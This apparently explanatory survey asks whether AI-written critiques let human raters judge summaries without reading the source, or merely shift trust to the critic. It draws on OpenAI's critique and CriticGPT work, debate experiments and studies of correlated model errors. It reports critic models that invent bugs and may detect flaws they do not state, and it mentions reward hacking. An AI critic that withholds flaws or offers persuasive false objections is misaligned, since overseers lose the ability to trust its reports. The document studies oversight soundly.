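# Whether model critiques replace reading the source or only transfer trust to the critic

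## The rater, the critic and the unread source

Model critiques are comments in which an AI model points out specific flaws in a text, usually one written by the same model or another. Researchers study them as an aid for people who must judge AI output but lack the time or knowledge to check it thoroughly. This work is part of *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard for them to evaluate. In an early example, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles.

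A critique of a summary can save its reader a lot of work. But if a critic claims that the summary gets the third chapter wrong, it is unclear what a reader who has never seen the original document could base agreement or disagreement on. Judging the critique may replace reading the document. Or the reader, who had no good reason to trust the summary's author, may have no better reason to trust the critic.

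The *source* is the document, record or body of text that decides whether an answer is right. The *answer* is the text being judged, usually a model's summary of the source or its reply to a question about the source. The *rater* is the person who judges the answer; a model in this role is a *judge model*. The *critic* is a model that has read the source and writes critiques of the answer. A *critique* names a specific flaw in ordinary language, and it is *valid* if the answer really has that flaw. Confirming this requires the source, which the rater may not have.

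### Why people judge text they have not checked

Length is the most obvious reason a rater might not read the source. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) cites the company's earlier work on book summaries. Reading an entire book is a lot of work, and raters had a much easier time when they could use chapter summaries.

Raters are short of time even when the text is brief. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to check single sentences from a chatbot's replies against the open web. Unassisted raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, a little over two minutes each. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe that model outputs are growing longer and more complex, and that time pressure contributes to errors of judgement that training then builds into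 the system.

A rater may also lack the expertise to use a source that is open on the screen. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Jan Leike and colleagues, 2018) lists things that people struggle to evaluate directly: machine code, a folded protein, a corporate network, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem take time to appear.

These judgements matter largely because developers train models on them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or grade a model's outputs, and developers use those judgements to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what people will approve of. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The resulting incentive, as Saunders and colleagues put it, is to "give outputs humans don't find flaws in". An answer can meet that standard because it has no flaws or because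 the rater misses them, and a rater who has not read the source will miss many.

In training, approving a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. Outside training, evaluators make the same judgement when they decide whether a model is fit for release, as do readers when they decide whether to act on a summary.

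Developers increasingly let models do the grading instead of people, a shift that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes to economics. But safety frameworks and regulation list human oversight as a requirement, and Shi and colleagues argue that oversight of AI still "bottoms out in human judgement". If so, weak human raters remain a problem even where models produce most of the labels.

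In the 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues proposed strengthening the rater through *recursive reward modeling*. Developers first train an agent on a task simple enough for people to judge unaided. That agent then helps people judge the next agent, which has a harder task, and so on. One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Grading a novel means reading it, so assistant agents help the user grade it by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and tracing how the characters develop. A critic is this kind of assistant, and the model under training has to produce outputs in which people find no flaws even with the critic's help.

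Leike and colleagues acknowledged that as the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluating and leaves more of the detail to automated systems, once the user trusts them. They also left open whether mistakes by the early assistants would accumulate in the later agents. Their scheme therefore relied on trust in the assistant from the start, but they did not settle what would justify that trust.

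The scheme also depends on the assumption that judging the assistance is easier than judging the original work. Saunders and colleagues give the example of software, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. This is plausible, but a programmer verifies a bug by looking at the code, and without the code can neither find the bug nor verify it. The central question is whether a rater without the source is in a similar position.

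### Four levels of access

Some raters are better placed than others to check a critique, because their access to the source differs. A rater may have the full source, a source that takes extra time to consult, only excerpts, or no access at all.

A rater with the *full source* has the whole text and the time to use it, as in the annotation guidelines of *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). Each annotator receives a source document and six candidate summaries in random order, must first verify the summaries' claims against the document, and may not use AI assistance.

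A rater with the *source at a cost in time* can look things up, but each lookup takes time that could be spent elsewhere. The DeepMind raters with their web searches were in this position. The raters in the 2022 OpenAI experiment were somewhere between the two levels. They had no time limit and could see the whole passage, which was at most 3,840 tokens (word fragments), or a little under 3,000 words. But their instructions were to read only as much as they needed to write their critiques. The task took them up to about ten minutes.

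With *excerpts only*, the rater sees passages that someone else chose. This is roughly how several experiments on *debate* work, where two models argue against each other and a rater decides between them. In the hidden-passage versions that Elasky and colleagues review, the debaters can read a text that the rater cannot, so the rater gets evidence from it only through their arguments.

In the most limited case, the rater has only the answer and what the models say about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, put non-experts in this position. Participants read a short debate with three turns a side, then chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. The study is a slightly imperfect example because the debaters had no private document either and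 argued from what the model already knew.

A rater who *cannot consult the source* sees at most excerpts of it. A *hidden-source setting* is an experiment or task in which the critic or debater can read the source but the rater cannot.

Most experiments on critiques have let the rater see the source as well as the critique. The 2022 raters could scroll through the passage. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, where a critic comments on solutions to programming and logic puzzles, the judge model sees both the puzzle and the proposed solution. These experiments show how much a critique helps someone who could, with effort, have checked the work, and the results may not carry over to someone who could not. In their review of earlier debate experiments, Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate weakens once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came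 from giving the judge evidence from the passage rather than from better checking.

### Two critiques without their texts

Two critiques from the samples that Saunders and colleagues published make the rater's position concrete.

In the first example, the source is a short story about a quiet king who gives no orders and does every job himself. A model asked to summarise the setting wrote that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The critique is valid, because the narrator thanks "king Steve. Minecraft Steve."

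A rater who hasn't read the story can still check much of this critique. The rater can see that the answer doesn't mention a game, and can judge by common sense that a summary of the setting should say so if the story takes place in one. Whether it does is harder to check. Without any of the source, the rater can only weigh plausibility, though the answer contains a faint clue, since its narrator wonders why this king is so different from everyone else. Excerpts would nearly settle the question, because the line about Minecraft Steve is strong evidence by itself. The title would also be enough, since it appears elsewhere in the samples as *The King (Minecraft short story)*.

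The second critique is harder. The source is a news article about coronavirus measures in Los Angeles. The model's summary mentions the Navy hospital ship Mercy and adds that the city "was using it to move people away from coronavirus hotspots." According to the critique, this claim about the ship isn't in the article. A labeler who had the article marked the critique as helpful.

A rater without the article can confirm only that the summary contains the sentence about hotspots. According to the critique, the article never makes that claim. An excerpt in which the article makes the claim would refute the critique, but confirming the critique requires reading the whole article and not finding the claim.

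The rater could not check the critique by looking up the ship, because the critique is about what the article says. If the article had made a false claim about the ship, a faithful summary would have repeated it. Looking up the ship could also mislead a careful rater. Military Sealift Command's *USNS Mercy Arrives in Los Angeles* (2020) describes it as a referral hospital for patients without COVID-19 who were already in hospitals on shore. Taking uninfected patients out of crowded hospitals sounds rather like moving people away from coronavirus hotspots, so the unsupported sentence would seem more plausible. The rater needs to read the article itself. NBC Los Angeles' *LA Convention Center Transforms Into a Federal Field Hospital* matches the summary almost point for point and may be that article. It reports that the Mercy had received its first three patients and would not take coronavirus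 cases, but it doesn't mention hotspots.

A rater also can't learn much from the wording of such a critique. Another summary in the samples describes a tense conversation between a couple, in which the man "wants to oil up the conversation" and the woman is holding onto "some blunt anger". The critic objected to each detail, saying that the story does not support it. The critic model scored the two objections almost equally for helpfulness, at 0.886 for the one about the man and 0.917 for the one about the woman. The labeler, who had the story, accepted only the objection about the woman. A labeler could also reject a critique as unhelpful, so the rejection need not mean that the other objection was false. It is hard to see how a rater without the story could have known which objection to accept.

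### Three views and a measure

There are three views of what critiques do for a rater who hasn't read the source. The first is that they can replace reading, because a critique narrows the rater's task from judging a whole source to judging one specific point, which people can do well enough. The second is that critiques only transfer trust to the critic, because a rater who cannot open the source cannot tell a valid critique from an equally convincing invalid one, and so ends up repeating the critic's verdict. The third is that the outcome depends on whether there is also evidence the rater can check, an opponent to argue against the critic, or further critics to examine the critiques.

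Elasky and colleagues distinguish between treating what a critic says as a claim to verify and treating it as testimony. Accepting a critique because the critic made it, without testing its content, is *deference*.

Deference is hard to spot from accuracy alone. If a critic writes 100 critiques and 90 are valid, a rater who accepts every one is right 90 times without checking anything. A second rater, who tests each critique as well as possible and accepts 80% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones, is right only 80 times. If the critic gets worse and only half of its critiques are valid, the deferring rater is right 50 times, while the rater who checks is still right 80 times.

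The *acceptance gap* is the rate at which raters accept valid critiques minus the rate at which they accept invalid ones. The rater who checks has a gap of 60 percentage points with either critic. The rater who takes the critic's word accepts everything, so the gap is zero. Rejecting everything also gives zero, so it is worth reporting both rates along with the gap. If critiques can replace reading the source, the gap should stay wide when raters can't read it. If critiques only transfer trust to the critic, the gap should shrink towards zero, however reliable the critic is. If the answer depends on structure, the gap should widen when raters get the right kind of help.

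To measure the gap, someone who has read the source must first decide which critiques are valid. Those judgments are not entirely reliable, since the 2022 labelers agreed only about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, even with the passages available to them.

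## The case that critiques can stand in for reading

The case for critiques is that confirming an error takes less reading than finding one. A rater who searches a summary for errors has to compare it with the whole source, because an error could be anywhere. If a critic does the searching and names an error, the rater only has to check one place to judge whether the error is real.

Suppose, for illustration, that a critic offers eight critiques and the rater can settle each by reading 50 words of the source. The rater then reads 400 words, whether the source is a 3,000-word article or a 100,000-word book. The idea therefore appeals to people who expect to supervise models on very large tasks. In the long run, OpenAI wanted assistants that could "take on all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation", so that people could concentrate on communicating their preferences.

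Saunders and colleagues compare the idea to proof systems in computer science, where checking a proof can take far less work than finding one. They also built four artificial tasks in which judging a critique is easier than judging an answer. In one, a model assigns true or false to each variable in a long logical formula made up of clauses, and the answer fails if any clause is false. Anyone checking the answer has to work through the clauses, but a critique names a single false one, which takes seconds to check.

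The comparison is weaker for reading comprehension, another of the four tasks. A typical critique is that the model gave the wrong number of tips in an article and that the right number is two. The researchers had programs judge the critiques, and a program with the answer key can confirm this one immediately, but a person without the key would have to read the article and count the tips.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, state more carefully when the argument works. They call a field *witness-admitting* if wrong answers in it have "witnesses", objects that prove an error and that a person can check using only a short excerpt of the answer. Examples include a counterexample to a lemma and a test that a program fails. Someone who can't certify a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether one step follows from the one before. The rater has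 a limited budget for each witness and upholds it, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. Marro and colleagues also require that the rater never uphold an invalid witness, so an upheld witness proves the answer wrong. If the critics who examined an answer find no witness, it may still be wrong.

The definition refers to an excerpt *of the answer*. A proof contains its own steps, so a rater who has the proof has most of what they need to check a complaint about it. A summary does not contain its source, so to apply the argument to summaries we have to assume that the rater can also see the relevant part of the source.

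Even then, the argument covers some critiques better than others. One passage is often enough to check a critique that the summary contradicts the source or leaves out something important, but no single passage can establish that nothing in the source supports a claim, as with the hospital ship in Los Angeles. Saunders and colleagues also acknowledge that, regardless of access, there may sometimes be no easier task to hand to the rater. For example, judging a plan to solve climate change may raise hard economic questions, and judging the answers to those may in turn require predictions about the climate.

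### The 2022 assistance experiment

Saunders and colleagues tested the idea on summaries that cover one topic within a text. They asked labelers, whom OpenAI paid by the hour, to write as many different critiques of each summary as they could. They chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, longer than any the model had trained on, because they expected help to matter more with long passages.

Labelers worked alone in half of the conditions. In the other half, they saw up to eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed. Each critique came with the model's own estimate of how helpful it was, and the highest-scoring ones were listed first. Labelers could press a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it.

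There were three kinds of summary. The model that wrote the critiques also wrote one kind. Labelers wrote the other two, with the same labeler writing an honest summary and one with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw for each question. Each kind appeared with and without help, making six conditions. Six labelers who had not seen the text before took one condition each.

Labelers working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the model's own summaries and gave the summaries an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the model's critiques, they found something to criticise in 78%, and the average rating fell to 4.9. Over the whole experiment, seeing the model's critiques raised the number of critiques labelers made by about half. The largest increase was in minor complaints and complaints about missing information, although labelers also found more inaccuracies and serious flaws.

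In an earlier trial, labelers found more critiques with help and spent no more time per summary. Without help, they found an average of 0.74 critiques in 6.27 minutes. They found 1.06 in 5.82 minutes when given four model critiques, and 1.31 in 6.26 minutes when given eight. This is roughly what one would expect if the critic was doing the searching.

We would also expect this if labelers were accepting false critiques. Saunders and colleagues recognized that they could not distinguish a good critique of a bad summary from a misleading critique of a good one by the counts alone, so they used the deliberately misleading summaries to tell them apart. The labelers who wrote these summaries were told to make them clearly wrong in a way that would take a reader a long time to discover, for instance by contradicting a hard-to-find part of the text, and to write down the critique that would expose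 the flaw. Later they checked whether any of the critiques submitted by other labelers described the planted flaw, and judged whether the rest were valid.

In one of these summaries, Israeli soldiers came to take Yafa's mother in the winter of 1990. The critic objected that they took her father. A labeler with the passage can find the part about that winter and check which is right. The summary's writer doesn't need to check, because they read the text and planted the error.

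The misleading summaries gave these results, with a margin of one standard error where the paper gives one:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the planted flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of submitted critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid critiques of other flaws, per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

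The first row is the paper's best evidence that critiques can replace some of the reading. Labelers who saw critiques took about as long as those who worked alone but caught many more deliberately hidden errors. The second row suggests that they did not do this by lowering their standards. The difference in the last row is small and could be noise.

Even with help, labelers missed 55% of the planted flaws, so the critiques were a poor replacement for a thorough reading. The share of invalid critiques hardly changed, but the figures in the table imply that their number rose from about 0.23 per summary without help to 0.39 with it.

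It is harder to say how carefully labelers examined the model's critiques. They edited only 15.3% of the ones they used, which could mean that the critiques were good or that nobody looked at them closely. Labelers did not accept everything, since they saw up to eight critiques and submitted an average of about 1.4 on the misleading summaries. But the list was sorted by score, and a labeler who just took the top critique would also have left most of the list unused. The acceptance gap would help to decide between these readings, but it can't be calculated from the published results because the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged only the critiques that labelers submitted, not the ones labelers passed over.

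### What the labelers could see

The labelers had the passage in all six conditions, although they could skip parts of it and probably did. The experiment therefore supports the fairly specific claim that people who can consult a source, and read part of it, find more flaws when a critique shows them where to look.

Every condition included the passage, so the experiment can't show how labelers would have done without it. Testing that would need careful scoring, because a labeler with no passage could still "find" the planted flaw by accepting the critique that names it, and the 45% might not fall. The 71% would be more informative, because if labelers need the passage to weed out invalid critiques, the share of valid ones should fall without it.

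The tie-breaking method has a similar limit. It worked because the people who judged validity knew the text. When a critic is supposed to replace reading, usually nobody knows the text, and anyone who did could grade the summary directly.

There is also weaker evidence that critiques lead to better verdicts than that they help people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues first tried to test verdicts more directly by having labelers compare answers, with the combined judgement of five unassisted people treated as correct. Human-written critiques made a single labeler significantly more accurate, but model-written critiques brought only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the test because it needed too much labeling.

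Finally, the critic's training gave it little incentive to mislead readers. It learned by imitating critiques that people wrote and was not rewarded for persuading anyone. The researchers thought it unlikely to produce critiques that no labeler would have written, although it sometimes failed to state flaws that it could detect.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. OpenAI trained it with human feedback, so it did learn to produce critiques that people rated highly.

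Most of the training data came from a procedure called tampering. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Then they compared several critiques of the altered code.

This work strongly supports the first half of the case for critiques, that searching takes a lot of effort. Contractors who reviewed code without help had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes per example, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the critic did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, and then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

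The second half, that confirming is easy, looks shakier. McAleese and colleagues say they inserted bugs partly because contractors may struggle to tell whether a free-form critique is correct if it makes an obscure claim. When contractors already knew about a bug, they could check whether the critique mentioned it. Without a known bug, they agreed with one another less often, and a critic trained only on unaltered code performed much worse. This happened even though contractors could see the code, run it and consult reference manuals.

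CriticGPT also invented bugs. When contractors started from its comments, they often deleted some of them, and the resulting reviews were more complete than those of people working alone. These reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's own, but more than those people wrote without it. So contractors who could see the code filtered out some false critiques, but not all. In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing a bug the model invented.

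Another result from the same work is less impressive than it sounds. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person re-examined the example with the critique available, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" examples without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. But the critic had already picked out the suspicious examples for the first group, so the two groups are different, and the comparison includes no independent check of who was right. Some of the rise from 6% to 24% must come from good selection by the critic, some may come from better judgement by the rater, and some may come from raters whom the critique misled.

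OpenAI restricted this work to errors that a critic can point out in one place, and left errors spread across many parts of an answer for later work. That restriction matters because the whole argument depends on being able to look in one place. The answers were also short, and none required the critic or the contractor to search through a collection of files.

McAleese and colleagues contrast their work with earlier debate experiments in which the judges had not read the stories they were judging. They call those experiments a toy setting that was valuable for early research, and say the methods now need more realistic tests. Their own tasks are more realistic, but no longer hide the source from the judges.

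OpenAI has since used models to review its own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding systems quickly produce more than people can thoroughly oversee. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviewed every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. A positive reaction is weaker evidence than a confirmed bug, and Trębacz named over-reliance by developers as a risk. The reviewer also did significantly better with access to the whole repository than with only the proposed change, so developers checking its comments may sometimes need to look beyond the changed lines too.

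### Whether judging a critique is easier than answering

If confirming a flaw is the easier job, a weak judge should be able to do it for answers it could not have produced. Marro and colleagues tested this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. In each of 44 areas of mathematics, every model wrote a question and the others answered it. The model that wrote the question could then accept an answer or attack it with a critique, and the two models could argue for up to five turns each. The other six models voted on the critique. If they were not unanimous, the critique went to a person.

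Marro and colleagues tested eight models, using GPT-5.4-high, a much stronger model, as the reference. Judged against that reference, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% for GPT-3.5 to 99% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. The models differed far less in judging critiques, agreeing with the reference 88% to 96% of the time. GPT-3.5 agreed with it on 95.3% of critiques, despite answering so few questions correctly. Marro and colleagues conclude that a judge can assess a critique of an answer without being able to answer the question.

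The result is striking, but the agreement figure has a problem. Marro and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's accepted critiques that are valid with the share of valid critiques that it accepts. For GPT-3.5 the score is 0.976. Agreement of 95.3% gives exactly that score if the model and the reference never agreed that a critique was *invalid*, since 2 × 0.953 / (1 + 0.953) = 0.976. The scores of the other seven models fit the same formula to within about 0.001. The test seems to have contained hardly any critiques that both the model and the reference rejected. A judge who accepted every critique could have scored about as well, and would have had an acceptance gap of zero.

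The votes in the main experiment were just as lopsided. Of roughly 620 critiques of answers, the panels unanimously upheld 566, rejected 10 and sent 44 to people. The critics were evidently right most of the time, but the votes are much weaker evidence about whether a weak judge would notice if they were wrong.

One case in the paper gives some reason for doubt. A model answering a question about operators on a Hilbert space called a quantity the "trace norm" when it was the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. The critic pointed this out, and the model conceded. Five of the six judges upheld the critique. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted against it, even though it wrote in its reasons that the critique was valid.

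The human judges in the experiment needed more than a quick look at each critique. They took about 90 hours to judge 186 critiques, including those from preliminary work, or nearly half an hour each. They had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. These critiques were presumably harder than average, since people mainly saw the ones on which the models disagreed. Still, half an hour is a long time for an expert to judge one local claim, even if certifying the complete answer would have taken longer.

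The critics also missed some errors. Marro and colleagues examined pairs of answers to the same question in which both answers had survived criticism. GPT-5.4-high judged 160 of the 3,779 pairs to be incompatible, meaning at least one answer in each must be wrong. The rate of incompatibility was between 14.5% and 18.3% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models.

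*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a judge can recognise a bad critique. It collects long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, law, coding and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts marked the errors. It then tests whether models can detect that a solution is flawed and identify the error. These turned out to be partly separate skills. On one set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The medical results also support letting a model search for errors. A single clinician correctly described the error in only 34% of the flawed solutions, against 80% for the best model.

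The coding problems include a test that resembles a rater's job. The judge sees a programming problem, a proposed solution, and an argument about whether the solution is correct, and must decide whether the argument is right. Human experts reached an F1 score of 0.89 and the best model 0.97. When the argument was faulty, the judge also had to explain what was wrong with it. The experts' explanations matched the reference in about 60% of cases, and the best model's in 77%.

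Recchia and colleagues then picked out the arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. On these, the experts' success rate dropped to 26% and the best model's to 40%. A rater is in the same position when a critic correctly marks an answer as flawed but describes a flaw that isn't there. The rater has the program and the skill to read it, but still usually fails to say what is wrong with the critique. These figures may somewhat overstate the difficulty, because experts often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, and explaining a fault is harder than suspecting one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but there is no reason to expect the experts to improve.

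How much this matters depends on how the rater's judgement will be used. If a developer only needs to know whether to reward an answer, rejecting a flawed answer for the wrong reason still produces the right label. Recchia and colleagues reply that a method that gets labels right without finding the real errors may not keep working on harder problems. For someone correcting a summary, the harm is more immediate, because acting on the critique would change the wrong sentence.

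A judge who looks in the right place can still miss an error. Elasky and colleagues found that when judge models wrongly approved a solution to a grid puzzle, they had nearly always tested the proposed rule on the proposer's own examples and never on the grid it was supposed to solve. Judge models can also wrongly accept critiques. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and an AI "meta-reviewer" also judged whether the reviewers' points were correct. The meta-reviewer wrongly accepted 13 points, 10 of them from AI reviewers. The study suggests that it had learned to treat specific claims as likely to be true.

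In one of these cases, an AI reviewer objected that other scientists could not reproduce a paper's results because its online repository contained Git LFS pointer files, which are small placeholders for large files stored elsewhere. The meta-reviewer found this detail especially persuasive, but both experts rejected the objection. The repository did contain pointer files, but they were a normal product of how it was set up, and the data were available on request, as stated elsewhere in the paper.

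## The case that trust only moves to the critic

The labelers in the 2022 experiment could open the passage whenever a critique looked doubtful. On the opposing view, a critique without the passage is worth only as much as the critic behind it. The argument goes like this:

1. A critique of a summary is valid only if the source bears it out. To tell valid critiques from invalid ones, a rater has to know something about what the source says.
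2. A rater without the source has two accounts of it, one in the answer and one in the critique, and the two conflict.
3. If the wording of neither account shows which is right, the rater can choose between them only by deciding which model to believe.
4. The rater could not check the author of the answer, and cannot check the critic either.

If this is right, the rater still relies on a model's word about the source, and only the model has changed.

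The summary about Yafa shows how strong step 3 can be. In it, soldiers took her mother, and the critic objected that they took her father. Suppose instead that the summary had correctly named her father and the critic had wrongly objected that it was her mother. A rater without the story would find the two critiques equally confident and detailed, and could not tell from the wording which was valid.

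Saunders and colleagues concede the point in their limitations, writing that misleading critiques of good outputs "may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor outputs". The problem can only be worse for raters who don't have the source passages.

Step 3 does not hold for every critique. A rater can confirm that a summary contradicts itself without reading the source, and can check part of the Minecraft critique using common sense. The argument applies only to the parts of a critique that depend on the source, which in Yafa's case is the whole critique.

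*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) borrows a distinction from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues. People can be vigilant about who is speaking, or about whether what the speaker says is coherent. A rater without the source can do little to check what a critic says, and so has to rely on judging the critic.

### What an objection is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much of the rater's verdict comes from the critic. Suppose 30% of summaries are flawed, and the critic objects to 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. For simplicity, assume that an objection to a flawed summary always names the real flaw.

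Out of 1,000 summaries, 300 are flawed and 700 are sound. The critic flags 240 of the flawed summaries and 140 of the sound ones. Of the 380 flagged summaries, 240 are flawed, so a flag raises the chance that a summary is flawed from 30% to 63%.

If a rater then accepts half of the valid objections and half of the invalid ones, 120 valid and 70 invalid objections remain, and the valid share is still 63%. The share stays the same whenever the rater accepts both kinds at the same rate, including when the rater accepts everything. But if the rater accepts 90% of the valid objections and 30% of the invalid ones, 216 valid and 42 invalid objections remain, so the chance of a flaw given an accepted objection rises to 84%.

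The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before any objection, the odds of a flaw are 3 to 7. The critic is four times as likely to object to a flawed summary as to a sound one, so an objection raises the odds to 12 to 7, or 63%. The more careful rater is three times as likely to accept a valid objection as an invalid one, so that rater's acceptance raises the odds to 36 to 7, or 84%. If a rater has an acceptance gap of zero, acceptance leaves the odds at 12 to 7.

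The table repeats the calculation for two worse critics. It gives the chance that a summary is flawed, given that the rater has accepted an objection to it.

| The critic objects to | Rater accepts valid and invalid critiques equally often | Rater accepts 90% of valid and 30% of invalid critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of flawed and 20% of sound summaries | 63% | 84% |
| 80% of flawed and 60% of sound summaries | 36% | 63% |
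| every summary | 30% | 56% |

A rater who accepts both kinds equally often still benefits from a good critic, since 63% is much more informative than 30%. But the benefit comes entirely from the critic's two rates, which the rater has to know in order to use. A rater who mistakes the critic in the second row for the one in the first will think an objection means a 63% chance of a flaw when the chance is 36%, and reading more of that critic's critiques won't correct the mistake.

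The more careful rater has some protection against a bad critic, and benefits somewhat even from one that always objects. But according to the argument, nobody can rate a critique that carefully if it depends entirely on a source they haven't read.

### What the critic leaves unsaid

A rater also learns something when the critic does not object. In the example, the critic raises no objection to 60 flawed summaries and 560 sound ones, so the absence of an objection lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 10%. A rater can read an objection and notice that it seems odd, but when there is no objection the rater has nothing to examine, so the reassurance depends entirely on how many flaws the critic usually catches.

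One reason to be wary is that a model may detect flaws it doesn't state. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this by having a model write two answers to the same question and picking the better one in two ways. In the first, the model rated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower rating. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the researchers used those judgments to pick the better answer.

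If the critiques contained everything behind the scores, choosing answers by critique should have worked about as well as choosing them by score. On summaries, choosing by score gave better answers. The difference was about the same for small and large models, so there was no sign that it would disappear as models improved. The critiques did better when people judged eight per answer instead of one, but still seemed to fall short of the scores.

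This is decent evidence that useful information was not reaching the critiques, but it does not prove that the model was withholding specific flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might infer from a labeler's writing style that the answer is likely to have problems. It might also detect flaws it can't easily explain, much as a person can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to say how. On the artificial tasks, scores beat critiques for logical formulas, while critiques beat scores for addition and reading comprehension, perhaps because the critique method included a perfect check on whether each critique was valid.

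In a newer experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with a much stronger model. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a critic at Google DeepMind to assess solutions to mathematics problems. When they rewarded it for its own verdicts, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing a weaker judge model to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too erratic or too resistant to changing its verdict. The critic's ability to recognise an error did not easily translate into critiques that corrected the judge's verdict.

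Some flaws are also harder to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and models looked for errors in chains of reasoning, and both had the most trouble with omissions. Unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, a missing step gives the reader no particular place to look. The result may not fully apply to summaries, because a critic with the source can compare the two texts. Most of the 2022 model's critiques were in fact complaints about missing information.

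### Errors that the author and the critic share

The critic's silence is even weaker evidence that a summary is sound if the critic tends to make the same mistakes as the author. Suppose the critic in the example catches 80% of flaws in general, but only 40% of those in summaries by a closely related model. It then passes 180 flawed summaries along with the 560 sound ones, so its silence lowers the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 24%. A rater who relies on the 80% figure will think the chance is 10%.

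Saunders and colleagues trained one model as both author and critic, so that the critic could recognise any mistake the author could. This also means that if the author misreads something, the critic is likely to misread it too.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

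Hiding the answer did not solve the problem. When a model retried from scratch a question it had got wrong, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. These models were weak, and medical images seem harder for them to verify than ordinary ones, so a leading model reading an article would probably do better.

Using a critic from a different developer doesn't eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to the same questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, so a better critic may make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them with an accurate author model.

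In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so a lone dissenter was sometimes correct, but counting votes could not show when. A rater who has one objection but not the source has much the same difficulty telling whether the objection is correct.

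Different models can also raise the same false objection. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used judge models from four laboratories to grade short factual answers without an answer key. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. The judges were especially doubtful about capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. If several critics raise the same objection, a rater may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation when the critics only share a bias.

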